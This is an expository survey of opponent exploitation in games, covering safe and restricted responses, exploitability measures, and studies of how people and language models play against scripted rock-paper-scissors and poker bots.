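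The table gives results for four of the programs in the same unit. The averages cover all seven programs and a near-equilibrium one.

| Opponent | Equilibrium strategy wins | Best response wins | Its average against all eight | Restricted response wins | Its average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
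| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The best response to A60 won a huge amount from A60 and lost to each of the other seven programs. A60 is a weak player, yet it beat every best response computed for a different opponent. The restricted response to A60 won much less from A60 but lost no more than 45 to any program.

A small error in the model can also substantially reduce an agent's winnings. S1239 and S1399 come from the same equilibrium solver and differ only in how long it ran. Against S1239, the best response to S1239 won 106, but the best response to S1399 won only 75. The restricted responses to S1239 and S1399 won 111 and 105. The restricted response to S1239 could do slightly better than the best response because both were responses to an imperfect model in a simplified game.

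These results also show that a careful agent can have a low capture rate. The restricted response to A60 captured at most 24% of the available gain, and the one to PsOpti4 at most 49%. Johanson and colleagues had good models of both programs but gave up the rest of the gain to limit the risk.

### Trusting the model only where there is data

Using a single value of $p$ assumes that every part of the model is equally reliable. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, show that this can produce poor responses. Their opponent was an overly aggressive hold'em program that a counter-strategy could beat by at most 0.028 bets per hand. In situations where they had never seen the program act, their model assumed that it would call. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising $p$ made the restricted responses more exploitable and also less profitable against the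 real program. Even with a million hands, the responses at high $p$ did well against the model but markedly worse against the real program.

The method also depended on the source of its data. It worked with hands played against a player that never folds, which forces the opponent into many different situations. Hands the program played against itself were useless because they left much of the game unobserved.

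Johanson and Bowling's remedy, data-biased response, sets the trust separately at each information set $I$ according to the number of observations there, $n_I$. One of their rules is

$$p(I) = p_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{s + n_I},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest trust allowed and $s$ controls how quickly trust grows. If $p_{\max}$ is 0.9 and $s$ is 1, the trust is 0 without any observations, 0.45 after one and 0.81 after nine. Where there are no observations, the method assumes that the opponent plays freely, so the agent protects itself instead of relying on a guess.

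With this approach, 100 or 1,000 observed hands gained the agent very little, but they also made it only slightly more exploitable as long as $p_{\max}$ was below 1. Data from the program's self-play games became useful. A cruder rule that gave full trust after a single observation still did worse against the real program at high trust, so filling the unobserved gaps solved only part of the problem.

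### Gifts and safe exploitation

Restricted responses limit the agent's risk without removing it. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) asked when an agent can exploit an opponent and still guarantee itself the game value on average over the match. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved the conjecture in their 2015 paper.

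The solution is to risk only what the opponent has already given away. An opponent gives a gift when it plays a strategy that is not a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. If the agent plays that equilibrium strategy, it earns more than the game value without risk.

The agent must not count lucky wins as gifts. Suppose it plays uniformly in the first round of rock-paper-scissors. If it wins, it risks that point by playing rock in the second round, and otherwise it plays uniformly again. An opponent who knows this plan will play paper after losing the first round. The agent wins the first round a third of the time, so its average total over the two rounds is −1/3.

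To leave out this kind of luck, the agent keeps a tally $k$, starting at zero. It adds the average payoff of its own mixed strategy $x_t$ against the move $b_t$ that the opponent made, and subtracts the game value:

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(x_t, b_t) - v .$$

The agent may use a strategy only if the strategy's exploitability is no more than the current tally, $k_t$, so the tally can never fall below zero. The tally records the agent's total above the game value, with the luck of the agent's own random choices removed, so the agent is safe against any opponent.

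In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a strictly safe agent can never leave equilibrium. Uniform play, the only equilibrium strategy, earns zero on average against every move, so the tally stays at zero even if the opponent plays scissors every time. The agent's capture rate against the 60% scissors bot is therefore 0%, even if it knows the bot's exact probabilities.

Adding a fourth move, forfeit, which loses a point to any of the other three, makes gifts possible. If the 60% scissors bot forfeits once, the tally rises to 1 and the agent can risk a round of rock. The tally then rises to 2 if the bot plays scissors, or drops to 0 if it plays paper, in which case the agent has to return to uniform play. Since the bot is three times as likely to play scissors as paper, there is a two in three chance that the tally never returns to 0 and the agent can exploit the bot for the rest of the match, however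 long it lasts.

In Kuhn poker, a bot that calls a bet with the jack gives a gift, because the jack cannot win. The bot that bets and calls only with the king gives no gifts, even though a best response wins 1/4 of a chip a hand from it. Li and Huang's 12 Leduc bots with small deviations give almost none. A strictly safe agent would therefore win almost nothing from the king-only bot or the Leduc bots, however well it modelled them.

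Hidden cards make gifts harder to count, since the agent sees only what the opponent did with the one hand it held. The version that Jeary and Turrini describe assumes that the opponent plays as well as possible everywhere except in the actions the agent has observed, which gives the smallest gift consistent with the evidence.

### Weaker guarantees

Because strict safety rules out so much exploitation, researchers have proposed weaker guarantees. McCracken and Bowling (2004) proposed the first in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*. They limit the agent to strategies with an exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$ and change $\varepsilon$ during the match. Their rule resembles the tally above, but it adds a small extra allowance each round, such as $\beta/t$ in round $t$. The average allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent is safe in the long run but not in a match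 of fixed length. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* instead presents an algorithm that keeps the expected payoff above the game value with high probability rather than always. The algorithm can exploit opponents in repeated rock-paper-scissors.

Jeary and Turrini study games whose exact equilibrium can't be computed. Instead of the game value, they use the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy as the baseline. The agent keeps a running total of what it earns above this baseline, and switches to a best response to its opponent model when the total covers the extra risk. They guarantee that exploitation doesn't lower the agent's expected payoff below the baseline, a property they call prime-safety.

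A weaker starting strategy makes exploitation easier to justify. Suppose an agent's approximate equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to play rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each. Its worst case is a loss of 0.1 a round, against constant paper. Measured from that worst case, playing the 60% scissors bot adds 0.14 a round to the tally. After about seven rounds, the agent can risk a round of constant rock, which an agent that starts from the exact equilibrium can never do.

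The table compares four guarantees over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

| Guarantee | Most the agent can lose on average | Can it exploit the 60% scissors bot? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict safety | 0 points | No |
| McCracken and Bowling's allowance, with $\beta = 1$ | About 7.5 points | Yes, with very little at stake at first |
| Prime-safety, starting from 40% rock | 100 points | Yes, fully after about seven rounds |
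| Exploitability of at most 0.15 in every round | 150 points | Yes, for up to 0.12 a round |

An evaluator who reads that an agent is "safe" therefore needs to know which guarantee the agent has. Li and Huang use the last type.

### Li and Huang's agent

Li and Huang's agent starts each match with an equilibrium strategy and reviews it at six points in an 800-hand match. At each review, it checks which of the opponent's action frequencies have clearly departed from equilibrium and uses only those to build a cautious model of the opponent. For example, if an equilibrium player would call 33% of the time and the opponent has called 60%, with a margin of error of 8 points, the model sets its estimate of the opponent's calling rate at 52%, the end of the range nearest to equilibrium.

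The agent then computes a response to this model, using a form of data-biased response with seven levels of trust from 0 to 0.9. It raises its level of trust by at most two steps per review. Before playing a new strategy, it computes the strategy's exact exploitability and discards the strategy if this exceeds a fixed budget, normally 0.15 chips a hand. Since this check doesn't use the model, a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but cannot raise its exploitability above the budget.

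Li and Huang compared the agent with five alternatives in matches against their 24 Leduc bots. They measured gains over the last fifth of each match, in chips per hand above the game value.

| Agent | Gain | Bots exploited | Highest exploitability of any strategy it played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 | About 0 |
| Exact best response to each bot | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Tries out a weakness, then exploits it fully if the trials pay | 0.034 | 11 | Not computed |
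| Coin toss between equilibrium play and a best response to the model | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with trust fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's agent | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

The coin-toss agent won about as much from the bots as Li and Huang's agent did, but was nearly 14 times as exploitable. Over 800 hands, a perfect adversary could win up to 120 chips on average from a player with an exploitability of 0.15, and 1,632 chips from one with an exploitability of 2.04. The agents' capture rates, 18% and 19% measured from the game value, don't reflect this difference.

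The coin-toss agent is so exploitable because a best response commits fully to every small advantage. The risk is worst when the opponent has hardly any weakness. Among the bots for which Li and Huang plotted a frontier, the best response to the mildest one was the most exploitable, at 3.01 chips a hand. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a bot that plays scissors 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each is to play rock every time, which gains an average of 0.01 points a round but risks losing a full point.

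A more careful agent can keep much of the gain from exploiting an opponent while becoming far less exploitable itself. Against a Leduc bot that calls far too often, a restricted response at a trust level of 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of the best response's exploitability. That result assumes an exact model of the bot. In Liar's Dice, the agent captured 67% to 100% of the possible gain from the bots whose weaknesses it had confirmed, and never played a strategy with exploitability above 0.003.

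Reviewing the level of trust during the match added little to the agent's winnings. Trust fixed at 0.5 won almost as much in the table, with slightly less risk. In a smaller comparison with six of the bots, Li and Huang's agent gained 0.234 chips a hand when they raised its budget to 0.30, and a restricted response with trust fixed at 0.7 gained 0.235. Both had an exploitability of about 0.25. A budget lets the user set the limit beforehand, whereas with fixed trust the user learns the risk only after computing the response. A trust level of 0.7 would have exceeded the 0.15 limit by 65%.

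### The audit with opponents that punish exploitation

Li and Huang also tested the agent against three opponents that change their play. The first computes a best response to the agent's current strategy whenever the agent changes it. The second plays with a large weakness as bait, then switches to a best response once the agent starts to exploit it. The third plays an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before it starts making mistakes. Each played five matches of 800 hands. For comparison, Li and Huang ran the first two against a version of the agent with no budget, which immediately plays a best response to its model of the opponent.

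| Opponent | Average loss per hand, with budget | Average loss per hand, without budget |
|---|---|---|
| Best response throughout | At most 0.063 | 1.79 |
| Bait, then best response | 0.009 | 1.25 |

The agent with a budget never lost more on average in any hand than the exploitability it had computed, within a tolerance of 0.005 chips. Li and Huang report the same for Liar's Dice and five-rank Leduc, for a total of 36,000 hands. This result mainly tests the program rather than the idea, since no opponent can win more from a strategy than its exploitability. The large losses without a budget are more informative, because they show how much an agent loses through ordinary overconfidence when an opponent sets a trap.

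Such an opponent could probably do more damage than the audit found. The agent's exploitability never rose above 0.069 in these Leduc matches, less than half its budget, so a more effective bait could have caused larger losses.

### Measuring the risk of an agent under test

If the evaluator can read the agent's action probabilities, they can calculate its exploitability as Li and Huang do. The evaluator freezes the agent at several points in the match, computes a best response to its strategy at each, and subtracts the game value from what that response wins. Both the average and the highest exploitability are worth reporting. An agent that plays rock with certainty in one round out of 1,000 has the same highest exploitability as one that does so in every round, but a far lower average.

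The risk over a whole match also depends on whether the agent reacts to losses. An agent that plays rock until it is 5 points behind, and uniformly after that, has an exploitability of 1 at the start but can lose only 5 points on average. An agent that always plays whatever beats the opponent's most common move, and breaks ties in a fixed order, can lose far more. If a bot favours scissors for the first 100 rounds of a 1,000-round match, the agent wins about 40 points. If the bot knows the agent's rule, it can then predict every move and win the remaining 900 rounds, leaving the agent about 860 points down even though it adapts throughout.

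If the evaluator can't read the agent's probabilities, it can run matches against bots that bait and punish, or train an adversary against copies of the agent. The amount these opponents win is only a lower bound on the risk. Lanctot and colleagues' within-population exploitability is also only a lower bound, because it covers only the 43 bots in their set.

An agent also takes risks when it tries to learn about its opponent. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a fixed risk budget to every strategy the agent uses, including those it tries only to gather information. Li and Huang's trial-based agent has no such limit, and it tests a suspected weakness by playing a full best response to it.

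### Caution or ignorance?

An agent may have a low capture rate because it chose not to take the risk. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* advises a player who has found no clear weakness after an initial period to keep playing the equilibrium strategy. Evaluators can measure the effect of such caution by comparing the agent with the frontier. If $\varepsilon$ is the exploitability of the agent's strategy $x$, the agent's shortfall from the ceiling is

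$$C - u(x,y) = \underbrace{C - F(\varepsilon)}_{\text{given up by limiting risk}} + \underbrace{F(\varepsilon) - u(x,y)}_{\text{lost at the same risk}} .$$

The table applies this to three strategies against the 60% scissors bot.

| Rock, paper, scissors | Earned | Frontier at the same exploitability | Given up by limiting risk | Lost at the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/12, 1/12, 4/12 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
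| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |

The first agent could not have won more without taking more risk. The second took twice the risk for the same winnings. The third has badly misread the bot, or isn't modelling it at all.

The evaluator can compute the frontier by finding restricted Nash responses to the bot's own script at several values of $p$. In Leduc, one calculation took Li and Huang about 7 seconds, so six points for each of 24 bots would take around 16 minutes. Straight lines between neighbouring points give a lower bound on the rest of the frontier, because a mixture of two strategies earns the weighted average of their payoffs and is no more exploitable than the weighted average of their exploitabilities.

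This comparison cannot show whether an agent took no risk out of caution or because it had not found a weakness to exploit. A uniform player's whole shortfall is counted as "given up by limiting risk", whether the player knows the bot perfectly or has ignored it. Both causes appear in Li and Huang's results. On the six-bot subset, doubling the budget raised the agent's gain from 0.160 to 0.234 chips a hand, so caution had been limiting its gain. In five-rank Leduc, the agent stayed almost exactly at equilibrium for 800 hands because it had not confirmed any small deviations in the bot's play, and a larger budget would not have helped. Asking an agent to forecast the bot's moves can help to distinguish the two causes.

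### Should risk count against a fixed bot?

If the bot never changes and the agent knows it, there is a good case for measuring only the capture rate. No opponent in the match can punish the agent for always playing rock, so an agent that hedges gives up points for protection it doesn't need. Lowering an agent's score for being exploitable would penalise it for correctly deciding not to hedge. The capture rate already reflects points lost by misreading the bot. For example, Li and Huang describe a method that immediately plays a best response to its model of the opponent, even while that model is uncertain, and it lost 0.66 chips a hand against one of the bots with small deviations.

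Exploitability is also a poor guide to results against ordinary opponents. Davis (2015) argues that it doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. Few real opponents know an agent's exact strategy and can compute a best response to it. Davis also cites extensive evidence that exploitability can correlate poorly with one-on-one performance.

The case against is that agents rarely know their opponent is fixed unless the evaluator tells them. An agent that commits fully after 30 rounds against an unknown opponent risks that the opponent will adapt, but fixed bots never do, so a test that uses them never penalises the agent for taking that risk. Developers who select agents by such scores would favour the ones that take it most readily. Johanson and colleagues' results suggest that these agents would then do badly against opponents even slightly different from the ones they had modelled,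 even if nobody had designed those opponents to trap them.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) distinguishes the danger of deceptive opponents from that of inaccurate models, and notes that most earlier methods handle only one. Exploitability measures the risk from deceptive opponents. To measure the risk from inaccurate models, an evaluator can take the agent's final strategy against one bot and compute what it would earn against similar bots.

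Which measure matters more depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether an agent can model an opponent, evaluators can tell it that the bot is fixed and score its capture rate. To decide whether to trust the agent against unfamiliar opponents, they should leave that information out of the instructions and report exploitability and capture rate separately, because a combined score would not distinguish a cautious agent from a reckless one.

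## What people and AI agents have done against scripted opponents

Most of the evidence on people and language models comes from one set of 15 rock-paper-scissors bots. Brockbank and Vul wrote the bots for experiments with people (*Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, 2024), and other researchers later ran language models against them. People exploited the bots' simple rules but mostly missed the complicated ones. The best language models of late 2025 learned faster than people and exploited some of the rules people had missed.

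A match lasts 300 rounds. A win scores 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Seven of the bots are stable, meaning they follow a fixed rule in 90% of rounds and play each of the other two moves in 5%. A player who knows the rule can therefore win 90% of rounds, while random play wins a third. The other eight are adaptive and search for patterns in the player's moves.

### Seven fixed rules

*Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (Brockbank, 2023) gives the results for the stable bots. About 31 students faced each bot. The table's last column is a capture rate based on wins instead of points, calculated as (win rate − 1/3) / (90% − 1/3).

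| Bot's rule | Best reply | Students' win rate | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Beats its own last move | The move that loses to the bot's last move | 59–67% | 45–59% |
| 2. Loses to its own last move | The bot's last move | 59–67% | 45–59% |
| 3. Beats the player's last move | The move that loses to the player's last move | 59–67% | 45–59% |
| 4. Copies the player's last move | The move that beats the player's last move | 59–67% | 45–59% |
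| 5. Plays the move that won the last round; after a tie, the move that loses to the tied one | The move neither player just used; after a tie, the same move again | 41.3% | 14% |
| 6. Plays the move neither player just used; after a tie, repeats it | The move that just lost; after a tie, the move that beats the tied one | 39.7% | 11% |
| 7. Follows nine instructions, depending on the last result and how the bot last changed its move | Depends on all nine | 34.1% | 1% |

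Brockbank words rules 5 and 6 differently. In his version, the fifth bot repeats its last move after a win. After a loss, it switches to the move that beats its last move, and after a tie, it switches to the move that loses to its last move. He ranks these two rules as more complex than the first four because the bot's next move depends on both players' last moves rather than only one player's.

The students learned the first four rules quickly. Against bots 5 and 6, they did better than chance only in the last 100 rounds, and even then they won reliably only after ties. Ties may have been easier because both players had just made the same move, leaving only one move to remember. The students never learned to exploit bot 7.

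Individual students' win rates varied widely around the average against bot 5, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Luck alone would produce about 3, so some students must have found much more of the rule than others. Against bot 7, the standard deviation was only about 4 points, so hardly anyone made progress.

No strategy without memory wins more than a third of rounds in the long run against any of the first six bots, so the students must have used earlier rounds, though not necessarily the bot's moves in them. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order wins 90% of rounds against the copying bot without looking at its moves. Brockbank left out a similar bot because a player could beat it by repeating one move.

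The students also had little reason to think hard, since they played for course credit. They saw only the latest round and the running scores, and took about 2.3 seconds a round on average. Their results show what people notice in quick play, and they might have done better with more time and a written record of past moves.

### Bots that look for the player's habits

The eight adaptive bots count how often the player has done something in a given situation, predict that the player will do it again, and play the move that beats the prediction. They differ in what they count:

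- Bot 8 counts how often the player repeats a move, switches to the move that beats it, or switches to the move that loses to it.
- Bot 9 counts the same three changes relative to the bot's last move.
- Bots 10 and 11 count which move the player makes after each of the player's own moves and after each of the bot's moves.
- Bot 12 counts how the player changes moves after a win, a loss or a tie.
- Bot 13 uses both players' last moves, and bot 14 uses the player's last two.
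- Bot 15 combines the last result with the player's previous change of move.

*Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) reported an earlier version of this experiment. In the 2024 version, people changed the simple habits that a bot was exploiting, but had trouble changing more complicated ones. Against the two hardest bots, they won less than a third of rounds. Random play wins a third on average, so the bots were exploiting them. The adaptive bots therefore give some measure of the risk a player takes, which the stable bots cannot.

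It is harder to say how much a player could win from an adaptive bot. A player who knows exactly how bot 8 works can predict its next move and beat it if she has repeated her moves more often than she has changed them. But her winning move adds to one of the other counts. Once two counts are level, the bot guesses between them, and she can no longer be sure of winning.

If she always takes the best odds for the current round, she will win about 61% of rounds. She can raise this to about 83% by planning ahead. When two counts are level, she can choose a move that wins half the time and loses otherwise, instead of one that wins half the time and ties otherwise. The riskier move puts one count in the lead, which makes the bot's next two moves predictable.

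### Gemini and GPT against the same bots

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) ran four language models against all 15 bots in November and December 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B. Each played 20 matches against each bot, or 90,000 moves per model. The models could reason before answering, and each prompt included every earlier round of the match. During the study, all the researchers worked for Google, which makes Gemini.

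| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT 5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots 1–4 | Well above chance | Well above chance | Above chance |
| Bots 5 and 6 | Near chance | Clearly better than people | Near chance |
| Bot 7 | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| Two hardest adaptive bots | Below chance | Slightly above chance | Below chance |
| Change during matches with stable bots | Improved slowly | Improved quickly | Got worse |

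Wang and colleagues plot the win rates for each bot but do not list the numbers. Against the stable bots as a group, both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, but less often than a player who knew the rules. By the end of the match, people's win rates were similar to those of the three stronger models, so much of the models' overall lead came from learning faster.

GPT OSS 120B's win rate fell as the match went on. Wang and colleagues suspect it could not make good use of a long history. Showing it only the last 20 rounds would test this.

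The language models could reread the whole match before every move, which gave them an important advantage over the students. Their prompt also asked them to consider the opponent's strategy. But the students knew they were facing a fixed opponent, which the models' prompt did not mention. The results are good evidence that these models can find and exploit simple rules when prompted to look for them, but weaker evidence that they reason better than people with the same information.

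The results are clearly better than those of earlier models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of ten-round matches in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, while GPT-4 could model its opponents to some extent but did worse than people.

### Programs that predict the players' moves

Wang and colleagues also looked for short programs that predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Each candidate program received the player's last move, the opponent's last move and the points won, updated its memory, and gave a probability for each next move. AlphaEvolve favoured programs that predicted well and had simple code.

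The researchers developed the programs on half of the matches and evaluated them on the other half. For each kind of player, they then chose the simplest program whose score was within 0.005 of the best. Guessing uniformly scores 0.333, and the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491.

All the chosen programs combine a value table, which records how well each move has done, with counts of the opponent's past moves, which they use to predict the next one.

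| Player | Entries in the value table | Counts of the opponent's moves | Also learns from moves it did not choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 3 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 27 | 9 | Yes |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 | 27 | Yes |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 | Yes |

A 27-entry value table has a separate value for each of the player's three moves after each of the nine combinations of last moves. Three counts record only how often the opponent plays each move, nine record what it plays after each of its own moves, and 27 record what it plays after each pair of its own moves.

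Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models won more often because they keep more detailed models of their opponents. They also caution that a program can predict behaviour well without being its cause, and suggest looking inside the language models for evidence of the program's calculations.

The programs suggest another possible explanation. The first six bots choose their moves using only the two players' last moves, so a 27-entry value table is enough to beat all of them. The three counts in the program for people don't help against bots 1 and 2, which play each move equally often in the long run. Students still won at least 59% of rounds against those bots, and the program closely reproduces people's win rates, so its success against them must come from the value table.

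The value tables for people, Gemini and GPT 5.1 are the same size, but those for the language models are learned faster because three entries change after each round instead of one. The values of the two moves that the player did not choose are also updated, based on what those moves would have earned. These extra updates alone could explain why the language models learned faster than people, without any effect from their larger sets of counts.

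The extra counts also poorly explain the models' advantage over people, which was especially clear against bots 5 and 6. Those bots' next moves depend partly on the player's last move. The value table includes the player's moves, but the counts in the Gemini and GPT 5.1 programs leave them out.

A value table of this kind and a count of the bot's replies can lead to the same moves. Researchers could refit the programs without the extra counts, and then without the extra updates, to see which improves the predictions more.

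The exact number of counts may not matter much either. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 predicted one another's behaviour almost equally well, differing by at most 0.017. The program for people was clearly worse at predicting the language models' behaviour.

### Finding the rule and using it

An experiment that changes what an agent knows gives more direct evidence about why it fails. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, using the seven stable bots and an agent called Hypothetical Minds. The agent uses a language model, mainly GPT-4o from 2024, to write theories about its opponent in plain English. It tests the theories by predicting the opponent's moves, then has the language model choose a move using the best theory.

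The agent won 74 to 77% of rounds against the first three bots, compared with 59 to 67% for students. Like the students, it did only slightly better than chance against bots 5 and 6, and no better than chance against bot 7. Unlike the students, it also failed against the copying bot, often deciding that the bot was trying to beat its last move. With Llama 3 in place of GPT-4o, the agent did well against the copying bot but struggled with bots 1 and 2.

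Writing and testing theories helped a lot. When GPT-4o reasoned about the history without this procedure, it won only 14 to 50% of rounds against the four simplest bots. When it chose moves without reasoning at all, it did no better than chance against six of the seven bots. About a year later, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 beat the simple bots without such a procedure.

Cross and colleagues then gave the agent different kinds of help.

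| Help given to the agent | Win rate against the copying bot | Win rates against bots 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 33% | Slightly above 33% |
| An example of a different rule of the same kind | 38% | 47% and 58% |
| A hint about what to watch | 47% | 67% and 72% |
| The bot's actual rule | Over 80% | Over 80% |

The agent could use these rules once it knew them, so its main difficulty was finding them. It did nearly as well when it chose the right rule from a list of all seven as when it was told the rule. Considering more theories at once did not help, and neither did making the language model's suggestions more varied. The hints worked better because they directed the agent towards the right kind of theory.

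Against Bot 7, by contrast, the agent still struggled after reading the rule, which took 352 words to describe. Giving an agent the rule is a useful control because it separates agents that cannot find a rule from agents that cannot apply it, and it doesn't depend on what an agent says it believes.

The agent may also have missed some wins because of how it tests theories. Each theory has a score between −1 and 1, which moves 30% of the way towards 1 after a correct prediction and 30% of the way towards −1 after a wrong one. The agent relies on a theory only when its score is above 0.7. A single wrong prediction lowers even a perfect score to 0.4, and the theory usually needs three correct predictions to get back above 0.7.

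Because the bots break their rules in one round out of ten, even the correct theory would be below the threshold in about a quarter of rounds. In those rounds, the agent acts on its newest theory, which may be wrong. This could explain part of the gap between the agent's 74 to 77% and the maximum of 90%.

Cross and colleagues ran only three matches for each condition, so small differences between conditions are uncertain. They present the agent as a model of human thinking, but the experiment does not show that people fail for the same reason the agent does. Giving students the same hints would test this directly.

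### A habit that looks like opponent modelling

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested six language models from 2024 and early 2025 against two bots from an earlier experiment with people. One bot's rule is to play whichever move won the last round, and the other's is to play whichever move lost. Each bot follows its rule 80% of the time and chooses at random after a tie. Each model played three 50-round matches against each bot.

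The table shows wins minus losses per match. Zheng and colleagues do not report the best achievable score, but the bots' probabilities imply that a best response would finish about 30 wins ahead against either bot. The last row gives the score of a simple comparison player, calculated from the same probabilities. After every loss, this player switches to the move that loses to the one it just played, and otherwise it plays at random.

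| Player | Against the bot that plays the last winning move | Against the bot that plays the last losing move |
|---|---|---|
| *Best response* | +30 | +30 |
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| o1 | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| *Simple habit after a loss* | +9 | −21 |

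On average, the language models beat the first bot by more than people did, and lost to the second. The first result may not mean that the models had learned to exploit the bot, because Zheng and colleagues found that many of them had the same habit as the comparison player. In matches between language models, GPT-4o and o1 made this switch after more than 70% of losses.

The habit happens to be the best reply to the first bot after a loss. If the bot has just beaten rock with paper, it will probably play paper again, and the habit is to switch from rock to scissors. Against the second bot, the same switch is the worst choice, because that bot will probably play rock, so one loss tends to lead to another.

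DeepSeek-R1's scores are close to the comparison player's in both columns. A player could therefore get such scores without learning anything about either bot, though R1 did not necessarily follow exactly the same rule. Comparing the results against the two bots reveals this problem.

People changed their play more. They repeated winning moves over 20 percentage points more often against the second bot, where doing so is the best reply, than against the first. Even so, they captured only about 7% of the available gain from the first bot and 21% from the second.

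The results for individual models are uncertain. A player who chose every move at random would have a standard error of about 3.3 in its average score over three matches, so most of the scores between −6 and 6 could be luck. GPT-4o's win over the first bot and R1's loss to the second are much too large to be luck.

Fifty rounds is also a short match. Bot 5 in Brockbank and Vul's set is similar to Zheng and colleagues' first bot, and students started to exploit it only after about 200 rounds. The language models may have needed more time too, although their poor results against the second bot show that their starting habits lowered their scores.

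### Poker agents that keep notes

Natural-language notes are easier to inspect than a player's habits, but they can also mislead. Lin and Hou used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, in 20 poker sessions with three agents each. In half of the sessions, the agents could keep notes about each other between hands. The agents also received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

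Lin and Hou rated the agents' understanding of their opponents from 0 to 5. Level 2 meant describing an opponent's general style, level 3 meant predicting what the opponent would do in a given situation, and level 5 meant considering what the opponent thought of the agent. All sessions with notes reached at least level 2, and most reached level 3 or higher. All sessions without notes scored 0. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this kind of reasoning.

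However, the ratings were based on the note files, which agents in the other sessions were not allowed to write. Those agents would have scored 0 whatever they had worked out about their opponents. They could still see information about the game in their prompts, so they may have formed opinions that nobody recorded. The instructions for agents without poker advice told them to track each other, so the agents did not start doing this entirely on their own.

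Lin and Hou also used a measure that does not depend on the notes, comparing the agents' opening decisions with a chart of which starting hands to raise and which to fold. Among agents with poker advice, those with notes followed the chart 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those without notes. The notes therefore seem to have changed how the agents played, but departing from the chart may gain or lose chips. The chart is a simple guide for cautious players, not an equilibrium strategy.

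The chip totals are inconclusive. Lin and Hou measured the gap between the richest and poorest player at the end of each session. The average gap was larger with notes, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a large gap could come from one agent playing badly. The reported average for agents with notes and advice is also 45,246 chips, although each of the three players started with 10,000, so the gap could not exceed 30,000 unless players could buy more.

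All three players could change their play during the session, so Lin and Hou had no maximum to compare the agents' winnings against. Replacing two of the agents with scripted bots would provide one.

### Controls in these studies

The table lists four controls for each study and for AlphaExploitem, the trained poker program that Murgoci and colleagues tested with and without its history.

| Study | Known ceiling | Comparison without history | Bots new to the player | Opponents that could punish bad habits |
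|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockbank and Vul | Yes, for stable bots | No | Yes | Eight adaptive bots |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, for stable bots | No | Uncertain | Eight adaptive bots |
| Cross and colleagues | Yes | No | Uncertain | None |
| Zheng and colleagues | Not reported, but easy to calculate | No | Uncertain | Copies of the model and five other models, in separate matches |
| Lin and Hou | No | No notes, but some information in the prompt | No scripted bots | Other copies of the model |
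| Murgoci and colleagues | Yes, with one error | Yes | Yes, for some bots | None designed to exploit it |

The language models' training data may have included descriptions of the rock-paper-scissors bots. Brockbank's 2023 dissertation describes the seven stable rules and links to the code. A model that recognised one of these bots would need far fewer rounds to beat it. Wang and colleagues' finding that the models learned faster than people is therefore the result that most needs repeating with new rules.

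New rules of the same difficulty are easy to write. For example, a bot could play the move that lost the last round and, after a tie, the move that beats the tied one. This rule would be closely related to those of bots 5 and 6, and a player that ignored earlier rounds would again win only a third of the time. If Gemini and GPT 5.1 learned it as quickly as the other two, memory of the published bots would be a less likely explanation for their speed.
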